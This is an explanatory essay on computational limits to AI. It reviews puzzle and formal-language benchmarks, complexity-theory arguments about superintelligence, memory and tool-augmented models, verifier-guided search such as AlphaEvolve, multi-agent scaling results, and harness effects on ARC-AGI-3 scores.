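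Utsho and colleagues proposed that a model that follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that relies on familiar patterns should collapse suddenly. But their formula for the Tower of Hanoi, used for the table above, gives a sudden drop even for a solver that follows the right algorithm and occasionally makes a mistake. They define the collapse threshold as the difficulty level at which accuracy falls most steeply. Every falling curve has such a level, so finding one does not show that the fall is sudden.

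The levels may not always measure difficulty as intended. In the Rubik's Cube task, harder levels use longer scrambles, and Utsho and colleagues list the scramble itself as the model's input. Anyone who has the scramble can solve the cube by undoing its turns in reverse order. This may be why all six models solved the first three levels and DeepSeek V3.2 also solved level six, despite the cube's roughly 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible positions. The results do not show which method the models used.

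### A test based on types of formal language

Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, chose a more theoretical measure of difficulty. The linguist Noam Chomsky's hierarchy ranks formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them:

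- a regular language needs only a fixed amount of memory
- a context-free language needs a stack, from which the machine can read only the top item
- a context-sensitive language needs memory proportional to the length of the string
- a recursively enumerable language may need the unlimited memory of a Turing machine.

The benchmark has 115 tasks. In a typical one, the model receives the rules of a machine and an input such as "abba", and has to give the number of steps, the final state and the number of marks the machine leaves. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right. The best of the 12 models, OpenAI's o3, got 28% of the tasks right on average. These are the results for four of the models, with context-free languages divided by whether the machine ever has a choice of moves:

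| Model | Regular | Context-free, no choice | Context-free, with choice | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33% | 21% | 29% | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 7% | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 21% | 24% | 7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6% | 18% | 22% | 9% | 10% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that performance strictly follows the hierarchy, with a steep drop at context-sensitive languages. Claude Sonnet 4 showed such a drop, but GPT-5 did better on the two highest levels than on either kind of context-free language, and DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on the lowest level.

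We have no strong reason to expect difficulty to follow the hierarchy strictly on short inputs. A language's place in the hierarchy depends on how much memory a machine needs as strings grow without limit. Ten steps of a Turing machine can be easier to follow than a thousand steps of a machine with fixed memory. Dong and colleagues used strings of similar lengths at each level, but two machines can take very different numbers of steps on strings of the same length.

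Some of the wrong answers may also come from unclear questions. In the paper's example, the rules allow two moves for the same state and symbol, and only the accompanying comments suggest which one applies. A model could follow the written rules and still give a step count that the checking program rejects.

DeepSeek V3.1 solved 12.5% of the tasks with one attempt and 39.1% when counting a task as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was right, a steady gain of about five percentage points for each doubling of attempts. The researchers found no hard ceiling and describe the problem as inefficiency. An ordinary program solves these tasks in under a millisecond, but the researchers estimate that 90% accuracy would take over 10,000 attempts per task and a perfect way to pick out the right one.

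Newer models have overtaken those in both studies. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was nearly always right in Tomlinson and colleagues' tests, although those tests used different tasks from the two studies.

### How to find the cause of a collapse

The TC0 bound applies to a single pass on inputs of unlimited length, while these models write thousands of tokens about small puzzles. A collapse at a particular size therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the bound, and no theorem in complexity theory implies that a model will fail at eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. The token limit does imply failure at a specific size of that puzzle, but the models failed well before it.

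Nwadike and colleagues argue that researchers can learn little about why a model fails from the accuracy of its final answers, and that they should also check the intermediate steps. A wrong move, a list of moves that stops early and a correct statement that a puzzle has no solution can all score zero.

A better experiment would vary the length of the answer separately from the size of the puzzle. The researcher could start the model partway through a correct solution and ask for only the next *k* moves, varying both *k* and the number of disks. If mistakes accumulate at a constant rate, success will depend on *k* but not on the number of disks. If the token limit causes the failures, they will appear only when the answer and the reasoning come close to that limit. If the model fails on large puzzles even when *k* is 1, it has trouble choosing the move, and it may lack either suitable training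 or enough computation for each move. Further training on small puzzles should help if it lacks training, and writing out more reasoning before each move should help if it lacks computation.

Meyerson and colleagues' million-move experiment tested *k* = 1 with 20 disks. GPT-4.1 mini had the method in its prompt and rarely chose a wrong move. The models Apple tested were also given the method in one test, but they had to write the whole solution in a single answer, and they failed with far fewer disks. The models and prompts differed, so the comparison is not exact. Still, it suggests that models fail at the Tower of Hanoi because they make mistakes in long answers, not because they can't find the next move.

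River Crossing could give a different result, because finding a good next move is the hard part. With three pairs, there are at most 128 ways to place the people and the boat on the two banks, so a short program could work out the best moves from every safe position. Researchers could then test a model on each position separately.

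## Do computationally hard problems keep AI near the human level?

A short program can solve River Crossing, but many other planning problems quickly become too hard for any known exact method as they grow. Some writers conclude that even a very advanced AI could not do much better than people, because the problems themselves are too hard. Unlike the theorems about transformers, this argument would apply to AI of any design.

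### The argument from hard problems

The argument is older than today's language models. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, science-fiction writer and technology forecaster Ramez Naam used it against the idea that an AI could rapidly redesign itself to far exceed human intelligence. His example was computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when the field began in the 1950s, yet exact calculations are still impractical for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods take time proportional to *N*².

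Naam then supposed that designing intelligence is also an *N*² problem. By his calculation, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The next two gains would be 19% and about 9%, because each growth factor is the square root of the one before. All the gains together would only double the AI's intelligence. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied that the outcome depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

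Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, expected plenty of work to remain beyond automation because theorists have proved that some problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers. In March 2025 he still thought AI was "three to five miracles" from human-level intelligence, according to The AI Economy's *Microsoft's First CTO Says AI Is 'Three to Five Miracles' Away* (2025).

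Keith Adams's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) gives the argument a more theoretical basis. Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, objects that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because the word has no technical definition. Computational hardness does have a technical definition, which covers every possible method of solving a problem. He concludes that hard problems will limit a superintelligent AI just as they limit people.

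The argument is strongest when one looks at what extra computing power buys. Scheduling a factory, packing containers and laying out a chip all involve NP-hard problems. Suppose that the largest problem a solver can manage has size 100. With more computing power, the largest size becomes:

| Cost grows as | 1,000 times more computing | 1,000,000 times more computing |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |
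| *n*² | about 3,160 | 100,000 |
| *n*³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2ⁿ | about 110 | about 120 |

If the number of steps grows as *n*³, a thousand times more computing power multiplies the largest solvable *n* by ten. If it grows as 2ⁿ, the same increase adds only about ten to *n*, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With the Held–Karp method, for example, a computer that can barely handle 20 cities could handle at most 28 with a thousand times more power and at most 38 with a million times more. If most important problems are like this, a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours could not solve much larger ones than we can.

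The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, lays out the premises behind this conclusion:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

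If all five premises are true, no AI will have large effects. Gwern's reconstruction extends this conclusion to many AIs together. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers each one questionable or false.

### Real problems are rarely the worst case

The first two premises assume that a problem's worst case is typical, and that an agent needs an exact answer and a method that works on every input. Fortune (2023) made this mistake about the travelling salesperson problem when it said that a few hundred points would take a supercomputer years, but Gwern cites exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities.

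Exact solvers can handle so many cities because they rule out large groups of routes without checking each one. To do this, they calculate a lower bound, a length that no route can be shorter than. One simple bound adds up the distances from each city to its two nearest neighbours and halves the total. It works because a route has to enter and leave every city, and each link joins two cities. If the lower bound for all routes containing a certain link is greater than the length of a route already found, the solver can discard those routes together. Practical solvers apply the same principle with much tighter bounds.

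Lower bounds also show how much longer a route could be than the shortest one. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest tour, which is equivalent to less than five extra kilometres on a journey of 10,000 kilometres.

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is another NP-complete problem that computers often solve at very large sizes. Engineers routinely use SAT solvers for computer security and software checking. Gwern quotes results from 2012 in which a solver called Lingeling handled a planning problem with 417,476 variables and 92.9 million clauses, the conditions a solution must satisfy. The number of ways to set that many variables has more than 125,000 digits. The solver doesn't have to try them all, because setting one variable often forces the values of many others. If a clause requires *A* or *B* to be true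 and the solver makes *A* false, *B* has to be true, which may settle a variable in another clause. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies which choices caused it and never tries that combination again.

This works because planning problems have a lot of regular structure. A random formula with only a few hundred variables can be much harder for the same program. So knowing a problem's size and complexity class isn't enough to predict how hard a particular case is.

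Protein folding, one of Naam's own examples, shows that AI can do well on the practical cases of a problem that is hard in general. In 1998, researchers proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in a simplified model where the chain folds on a grid. In 2020, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 nevertheless predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. The proof requires only that some sequences be hard, and AlphaFold does not have to work for every possible sequence. Evolution has mostly kept sequences that fold quickly, because a protein that took years to fold would be useless to a cell. AlphaFold could also learn from over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had already measured.

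Nature probably doesn't solve the hard cases either. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Scott Aaronson surveyed physical processes that might solve NP-complete problems efficiently, including protein folding and soap bubbles, and did not believe any would work.

People can also change a problem to make it easier. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but it can read its exact position from barcodes on the floor.

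### The same limit for people and machines

Even when a problem is computationally hard, its difficulty does not keep AI near the human level, because a limit that applies to both people and machines can be far above what people achieve. In *P ?= NP*, Aaronson (2017) points out that P ≠ NP would limit all ordinary digital computation and plausibly human brains too. To outdo people, he writes, machines would only need better imperfect methods than ours.

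Chess and Go, which Myhrvold used as examples of what computers do well, become extremely hard to play perfectly as the board grows. Programs still far surpass the best people at both games without playing perfectly.

Gwern replies to the third premise that complexity classes leave out constant factors. Two agents can use methods whose running times grow at the same rate even though one is thousands of times faster because of better programming and specialised chips. This reply is weak for problems that take exponential time in practice, since even a millionfold speedup adds only about 20 to *n*. A better method can help much more, as the Held–Karp method does for 20 cities.

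Gwern's reply is stronger against Naam's *N*² calculation. If the computing needed to design an intelligence grows with the square of that intelligence, a hundred times more computing gives ten times as much intelligence. Naam's gains shrink because he holds the resources for each round fixed, but a successful AI could acquire more. Gwern also quotes an earlier version of Naam's essay, in which the new AI was only 70% as intelligent as its designer. That result makes little sense, because the designer could do better by copying itself. Even if improvement levels off, it could do so far above the human level.

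### When small advantages have large effects

The last two premises are about the value of solutions, which complexity theory does not measure. In a competition, a small difference in performance can decide who gets the whole prize. Suppose a delivery company spends $97 for every $100 it earns. If better planning cuts its costs by 1%, its profit rises from $3 to $3.97, an increase of almost a third.

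Advantages also accumulate. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3,358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was about 2,882. Under the standard rating formula, the program's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^((2,882 − 3,358)/400)) ≈ 0.94.

Ignoring draws, that means Komodo would win 94% of single games but about 99.8% of five-game matches. Small advantages also compound in a task where any mistake means failure. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 61%.

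These examples show that small advantages can matter a great deal, but not that they always do. In noughts and crosses, for example, a brilliant player can only draw against a competent one. Gwern concedes that anyone who wants to predict AI's effects has to work out how extra computing changes performance on real tasks, and how that performance affects economic or military outcomes.

Naam has since moved towards that kind of analysis. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, but acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also finds runaway growth harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time for each round of improvement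 rapidly approaches zero. On the other side, Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a METR report that attributes perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI, based partly on unpublished data. This newer dispute is about measured rates of progress, and neither side needs to assume that AI research is NP-hard.

### Complexity as a rough guide

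Some critics of the hardness argument go too far by dismissing complexity theory altogether. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI*, for example, claims that the theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or people. But Aaronson notes a strong correlation between problems that have polynomial-time methods and problems that computers can solve efficiently in practice. Among the problems computer scientists care about, most of those with polynomial-time methods take linear, quadratic or cubic time, and most of the rest take exponential time with every known method.

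Approximation does not always help, either. In one NP-hard problem, the goal is to satisfy as many clauses of a formula as possible, where each clause is an OR of three different variables or their negations. A random setting of the variables fails a clause only if it gets all three parts wrong, which happens one time in eight, so on average it satisfies 87.5% of the clauses. Johan Håstad proved that unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a noticeably higher share, even for formulas that can be fully satisfied. By contrast, polynomial-time methods can get within any fixed percentage of the shortest route through cities on a flat map. Both problems are NP-hard, so it takes a more detailed analysis to tell how well each can be approximated.

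Successful examples may also make search problems look easier than they are, because people don't attempt searches that seem hopeless. Aaronson suggests looking for a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis of up to a billion lines, or for a ten-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia within a reasonable time. Both are NP search problems that would be worth trying if P equalled NP and the algorithm were fast in practice. Aaronson adds in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* that asking for the best possible solution often leads people to the hard cases.

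*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* recommends that designers of AI systems identify NP-hard tasks early, because doubling the computing power may help very little. They can then look for special structure in the problem or accept an approximate answer.

### Codes, chaos and undecidable problems

Cryptographers choose problems that are hard in typical cases. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A billion computers that each tested a trillion keys per second would need about 11 billion years to try them all. If an attacker's computers became a thousand times faster, ten more bits would restore the original margin with almost no extra computation for the user. The search time grows as 2ⁿ, just as the hardness argument says, provided that no shortcut exists. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, and proving P ≠ NP would not be enough, since it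 concerns only the worst case. A large quantum computer would break some widely used codes, including those that depend on the difficulty of factoring.

AI can become very useful without breaking codes. According to Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbreakable.

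Adams wants AI safety engineers to build barriers from computationally hard problems, as cryptographers do, although he offers no complete design. Such a barrier could protect a secret key from an AI. But the attacks that Gwern lists, drawn from leaked documents about the US National Security Agency, mostly bypass the mathematics. Spies stole keys, exploited faulty software and tampered with computers in the post. An AI could try the same methods, so strong encryption may not make the whole system secure.

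Chaotic systems limit prediction in a similar way. Small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially, and even a more intelligent forecaster would need better measurements to reduce them. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by ten doublings, or 20 days. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because very small errors grow faster than large ones.

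But an agent that can keep observing and acting may not need a long forecast. Gwern quotes a summary of John von Neumann's plan for the weather, which was to predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. A bicycle falls over if nobody steers it. No rider could plan a whole journey's steering in advance, but riders stay upright by making small, constant corrections.

No computer can solve an undecidable problem, however much time it has. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Another is to determine whether any given statement in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, is provable. Silicon Reckoner's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* bases its scepticism about AI in mathematics on the undecidability of first-order logic and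 the NP-completeness of SAT.

These theorems rule out a machine that settles every mathematical question. They don't show that people will stay ahead of AI, because mathematicians have no method that always works either. Aaronson calls human mathematics "an extremely hit-or-miss business" that relies on useful rules of thumb. A computer can search for proofs up to any given length, so the obstacle to proving a particular theorem is usually the size of the search.

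### When experiments set the pace

Some problems need information that nobody has yet, and getting it takes time. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence* gives the example of curing cancer, which requires experiments on living systems that can take years to respond. It also notes that Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%.

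If a drug takes two years to design and eight years to test, an AI that designs it instantly still leaves eight years of testing. But better judgement can reduce the number of tests. Suppose researchers test one drug at a time, and one candidate in ten works. They will need ten trials on average to find one that works. If an AI chooses candidates so well that half of them work, they will need only two on average, although each trial will take as long as before.

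*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* extends this argument to AI itself. It argues that a system becomes good at solving problems in general only through slow, expensive contact with the real world, so automated research inside a data centre would not be enough. This is plausible for skills such as managing a factory, but less convincing for mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can generate new problems and check the answers quickly.

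### How much room is there above human performance?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, propose a different limit. They think trained people already perform close to the best possible level in many real tasks because the remaining error comes from chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams and use simple automated tools.

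A common way to score forecasts shows why this might be true. The penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A less skilled forecaster who says 60% has an average penalty of 0.22. Chance accounts for nearly all of both penalties, so perfect judgement would improve the score only slightly.

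But the amount of chance depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has seen a reliable private poll may correctly give the same event a 95% chance. An AI might therefore do better than any team by reading far more, without judging the evidence more skilfully.

Research on human forecasters supports both sides. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance as they looked about five years ahead, which suggests that little of the available information helps predict events that far away. But in later tournaments on shorter-range questions, a small group of volunteers consistently did much better than the rest. Ordinary forecasters were therefore well below the limit of what can be predicted, and the best human teams may be too.

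Human performance alone is a poor guide to how much room for improvement remains. Chess grandmasters seemed close to perfect until programs exposed their constant mistakes, and natural proteins turned out to be far more predictable than human experts' results had suggested. However, a computer can learn about games and proteins from a huge number of examples with definite answers, while elections are few and their circumstances differ. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about elections is therefore more plausible than a general claim about human ability would be.

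François Chollet, who designs tests of AI, proposes such a general limit. He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, which matters less and less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. He grants that machines will have advantages in speed and memory, but thinks people can get most of these from external tools. Smith says human thinking may be near such a limit in some areas, but argues that AI could still transform the economy because companies can run as many copies as their computers allow. AI could also combine records from thousands of workers and sensors in a factory and find improvements that no individual employee would notice.

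## What do tools, search, checkers and multiple agents add?

Smith expects companies to run more copies of a model, which is one way to build a larger system around it. Developers also give models storage, program interpreters and automatic tests. These additions remove different limits, and how much they help depends heavily on the task.

### Memory outside the window

A language model with a fixed context window and no other storage is a finite-state machine, meaning it has a fixed number of possible states. If the model always picks the most probable token, the text in its window determines everything it does next, and the window can hold only a finite number of different texts. With 130,000 possible tokens and room for 256,000 of them, that number has about 1.3 million digits. Because the number is finite, the model cannot do some tasks once inputs are long enough. For example, no finite-state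 machine can check whether two strings are identical if the strings can be of any length.

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that external storage removes this limit. He used Google's Flan-U-PaLM, without further training, to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. His machine has only 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. When it reads a 0 in state A, for example, it writes 0, moves right and switches to state B.

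A small program around the model stores the tape, the head's position and one prompt for each state. At every step, it fetches the prompt for the current state, inserts the symbol under the head and sends the completed prompt to the model. The model outputs assignments for the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The program copies these into storage and repeats the cycle. Schuurmans restricted the program to simple text matching and counting so that it could not do the model's work.

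Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but one state ignores the symbol, so only 29 different prompts can occur. Schuurmans ran all 29, and the model answered each correctly. With random selection switched off, the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the simulation never goes wrong.

The proof assumes unlimited storage, and the prompts were fragile. Some other models failed on them, and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to prompts that contained an "else" branch. The model also does very little in the proof, since a printed table with 29 rows could do the same job. With unlimited storage, the size of the context window does not limit what the whole system can compute, but someone still has to supply the right program.

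Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how systems manage a limited window, object to many earlier claims that transformers can run any algorithm. The proofs usually let the window or the numerical precision grow with the input, so they describe a series of ever larger models. For one fixed model, the answer depends on what the surrounding software does when the text no longer fits:

| What the software does | Memory available to the system |
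|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | A fixed amount |
| Keeps the text in a queue, removing one token from the front and adding one at the back | Proportional to the length of the input |
| Lets the model read and write external storage | Unlimited |

A summary can hold only a limited amount of information. Suppose a model has to compare two random strings, each much longer than its window. By the time it reaches the second string, it has only a summary of the first. A 1,000-token summary holds about 17,000 bits, so many different strings must share the same summary, and the model cannot tell them apart. Cui and colleagues' proof assumes that the model cannot reread text it has summarised. Coding agents can usually reopen a file, so the bound does not apply to them.

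In the queue method, the model reads the first few tokens in the queue and adds its output to the back. Each step removes one token and adds one, so the queue never grows. Schuurmans and colleagues showed in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) that a model can simulate any Turing machine without separate storage if it can sometimes add two tokens instead of one. The queue can then grow without limit and serve as the memory.

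Storage can also save a great deal of time. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) analyses agents that split a task into subtasks but cannot look up results from branches they have already finished. In the Fibonacci sequence, for example, each number is the sum of the two before it. To find the 30th number, such an agent works out the 29th and the 28th separately, even though working out the 29th already requires the 28th. If it continues like this down to the start of the sequence, it handles about 2.7 million subtasks. An agent that stores and reuses each result needs only 31.

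### Letting a computer run the steps

Cui and colleagues point out that a system that can run Python programs is Turing complete, whatever model it contains. The interpreter provides all the computing power, and the model only has to write a suitable program.

A model that can run code doesn't have to write out every step of a computation. Writing out every step of the Held–Karp method for 20 cities would take far more tokens than the context window holds, but a program for it takes only a few hundred.

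Having a model write a program for a processor to run also changes how errors accumulate. If the model has an independent 0.1% chance of a mistake at each token, it writes a 300-token program correctly about 74% of the time. Testing the program on small cases with known answers will catch many of the incorrect versions. A processor can run a correct program for hundreds of millions of steps with practically no risk of error.

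An interpreter does not check that the program solves the intended problem. If a customer is home only in the mornings and the model leaves this out, the program will find the shortest route without that constraint. Code also helps much less with tasks that nobody can state precisely, such as making a letter more tactful.

### Many attempts and a checker

A system that can recognise a correct answer can solve a problem even if most of its attempts fail. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, the chance that at least one of *k* = 500 attempts succeeds is 99.3%, by the pass@*k* formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

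However, about 495 of those 500 answers will be wrong, and the system has to pick out a right one. Voting is unlikely to work when so few answers are correct. A checker can do it, provided that it is sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, and the system stops at the first answer that passes. That answer is correct with probability

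*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answer is right, if 1% of attempts succeed | Accepted answer is right, if 0.1% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 91% |

Allowing more attempts does not improve these figures. Problems that are harder for the model need a stricter checker. A test suite may accept a program that fails in an untested case, whereas a proof assistant such as Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof.

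The checker must also be fast. At a success rate of 1%, the system needs 100 attempts on average. Checking them takes less than two minutes if each check takes a second, but 1,000 hours if each check is a ten-hour experiment.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but often they are not. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is still 1%, but with 500 attempts at each problem it will solve only half of them. In the repeated agent runs that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, runs on the same task mostly either all succeeded or all failed, which suggests that this is common.

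Checking partial results helps far more than making more attempts. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of a proof's 40 choices right, it will almost never complete the proof in one attempt. If a checker can test each choice as soon as the model makes it, the system needs about two attempts per choice, or 80 in all. Most problems do not allow such an exact test at every step, but a rough score for unfinished work can still guide the search.

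### How AlphaEvolve searches

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, uses scores in this way. It searches for better programs by repeating a loop:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. The system picks an earlier version from its database and puts it in a prompt, together with a few other good versions and their scores.
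3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system makes the changes, runs the new program and scores it.
5. Promising versions go into the database, which keeps some variety as well as the highest scorers, and the loop returns to step 2.

The model can build a discovery over many attempts, using small improvements as starting points for later ones. Most bad suggestions waste only the time it takes to run them.

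AlphaEvolve revised a program that searches for ways to multiply matrices, and one version of that program found a method for two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers that uses 48 multiplications of numbers. The school method uses 64, and Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, uses 49. Anyone can check the new method by expanding its formulas and comparing them with the definition of the matrix product.

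The new method also works when each entry is a matrix, so applying it repeatedly multiplies large matrices in about *n*^2.79 steps instead of *n*^2.81. Mathematicians already knew methods with much lower exponents in theory, so the practical gain is small. But 49 multiplications had been the record for 56 years among methods for complex matrices that can be repeated in this way.

Google DeepMind also tested the system with parts of the loop removed. The results were worse when the model always started from the original program instead of building on earlier improvements. This suggests that the loop achieves more than repeated sampling from the same model.

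### When teams help and when they get in the way

Several agents can divide a task or review each other's work, but they also spend effort on coordination. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the simplest, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. The other three used a coordinator, debate between the agents, or both.

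The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave single agents and teams the same tools and the same total limit on reasoning rounds. These are the average results on five of their six benchmarks, with each team's score relative to that of a single agent:

| Task | Single agent's score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
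| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On the sixth benchmark, which used command-line tasks, separate agents did 2% better than a single agent and a team with a coordinator did 19% worse. Averaged over all the results, teams made almost no difference.

Records of individual runs help explain the contrast. In the financial tasks, one agent could study company filings while others looked at regulatory news and business operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to do these one after another and made little progress on any of them. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting. The multi-agent team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check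 an inventory that all of them could already see. Only the third agent did useful work, and the messages between agents used up part of the shared budget.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is a rough rule. Debating teams did slightly better than a single agent on the office tasks, where the single agent already scored 63%, and the statistical model behind the rule explains only 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it. The two programming benchmarks used only 20 problems for each combination of AI model and team.

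Teams of separate agents did worst overall, with an average success rate of 37% against 47% for single agents. But the step that joined their answers did not compare, test or vote on them, so this result is not evidence against repeated attempts with a checker. The experiment also used a fixed budget, so it shows when it is worth dividing a given amount of work among several agents. A team with a larger budget might do better.

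Larger teams of agents also use more tokens. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents built web applications in teams of different sizes. Total token use kept growing with team size, while the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. These figures do not measure whether the larger teams built better applications.

### The same model in different systems

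The clearest way to measure what a system adds is to keep the model the same and change the system around it. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,300 arithmetic expressions of up to 30 operators. In one condition, the model had to solve the whole expression in a single response, which could include written reasoning. In the other, the same model worked as an agent. At each step, it selected the next operation, a simple tool fetched the two numbers, the model calculated the result, and another tool wrote it back into the expression. The tools did no arithmetic and gave the model no feedback on whether it was right.

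On expressions with 30 operators, the agents scored 18 to 35 percentage points higher than the same models answering in one response, but they made about 60 calls per expression instead of one. On short expressions they were sometimes no better, because every extra call was another chance to fail. For GLM4.5-air, the model with the largest gain, mathematical errors over the whole test fell from 341 to 126, but badly formatted or unfinished answers rose from 11 to 90.

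ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so it is not simply the share of games solved. Under the rules at its launch in March 2026, a system that needed twice as many actions as the human baseline got 25% for that level.

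In September 2026, the benchmark's organisers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, which controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores at several levels of reasoning effort, with total costs rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
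|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two harnesses differed mainly in what information they carried forward. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The second harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and automatically condensed long conversations. On games Astra solved with both, it used about half as many tokens with the second.

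OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an earlier test in which keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old messages raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness at that time deleted the reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long. The model had a record of its recent moves but not of the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

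The gap depended on whether the system's memory contained the right information, not on Turing completeness. As ARC Prize describes them, both harnesses give the model a limited amount of text to work with, so both systems are finite-state machines by Cui and colleagues' analysis. The games are short enough for a finite memory to be sufficient.

Comparisons between models can also mislead when the harnesses differ. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. The fair comparison, on the standard harness, is 62.7% with 7.8%.

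ARC Prize also ran Astra in a system where it could write and run code, the third system tested. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised the score of Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, from 30% to 100% on the benchmark.

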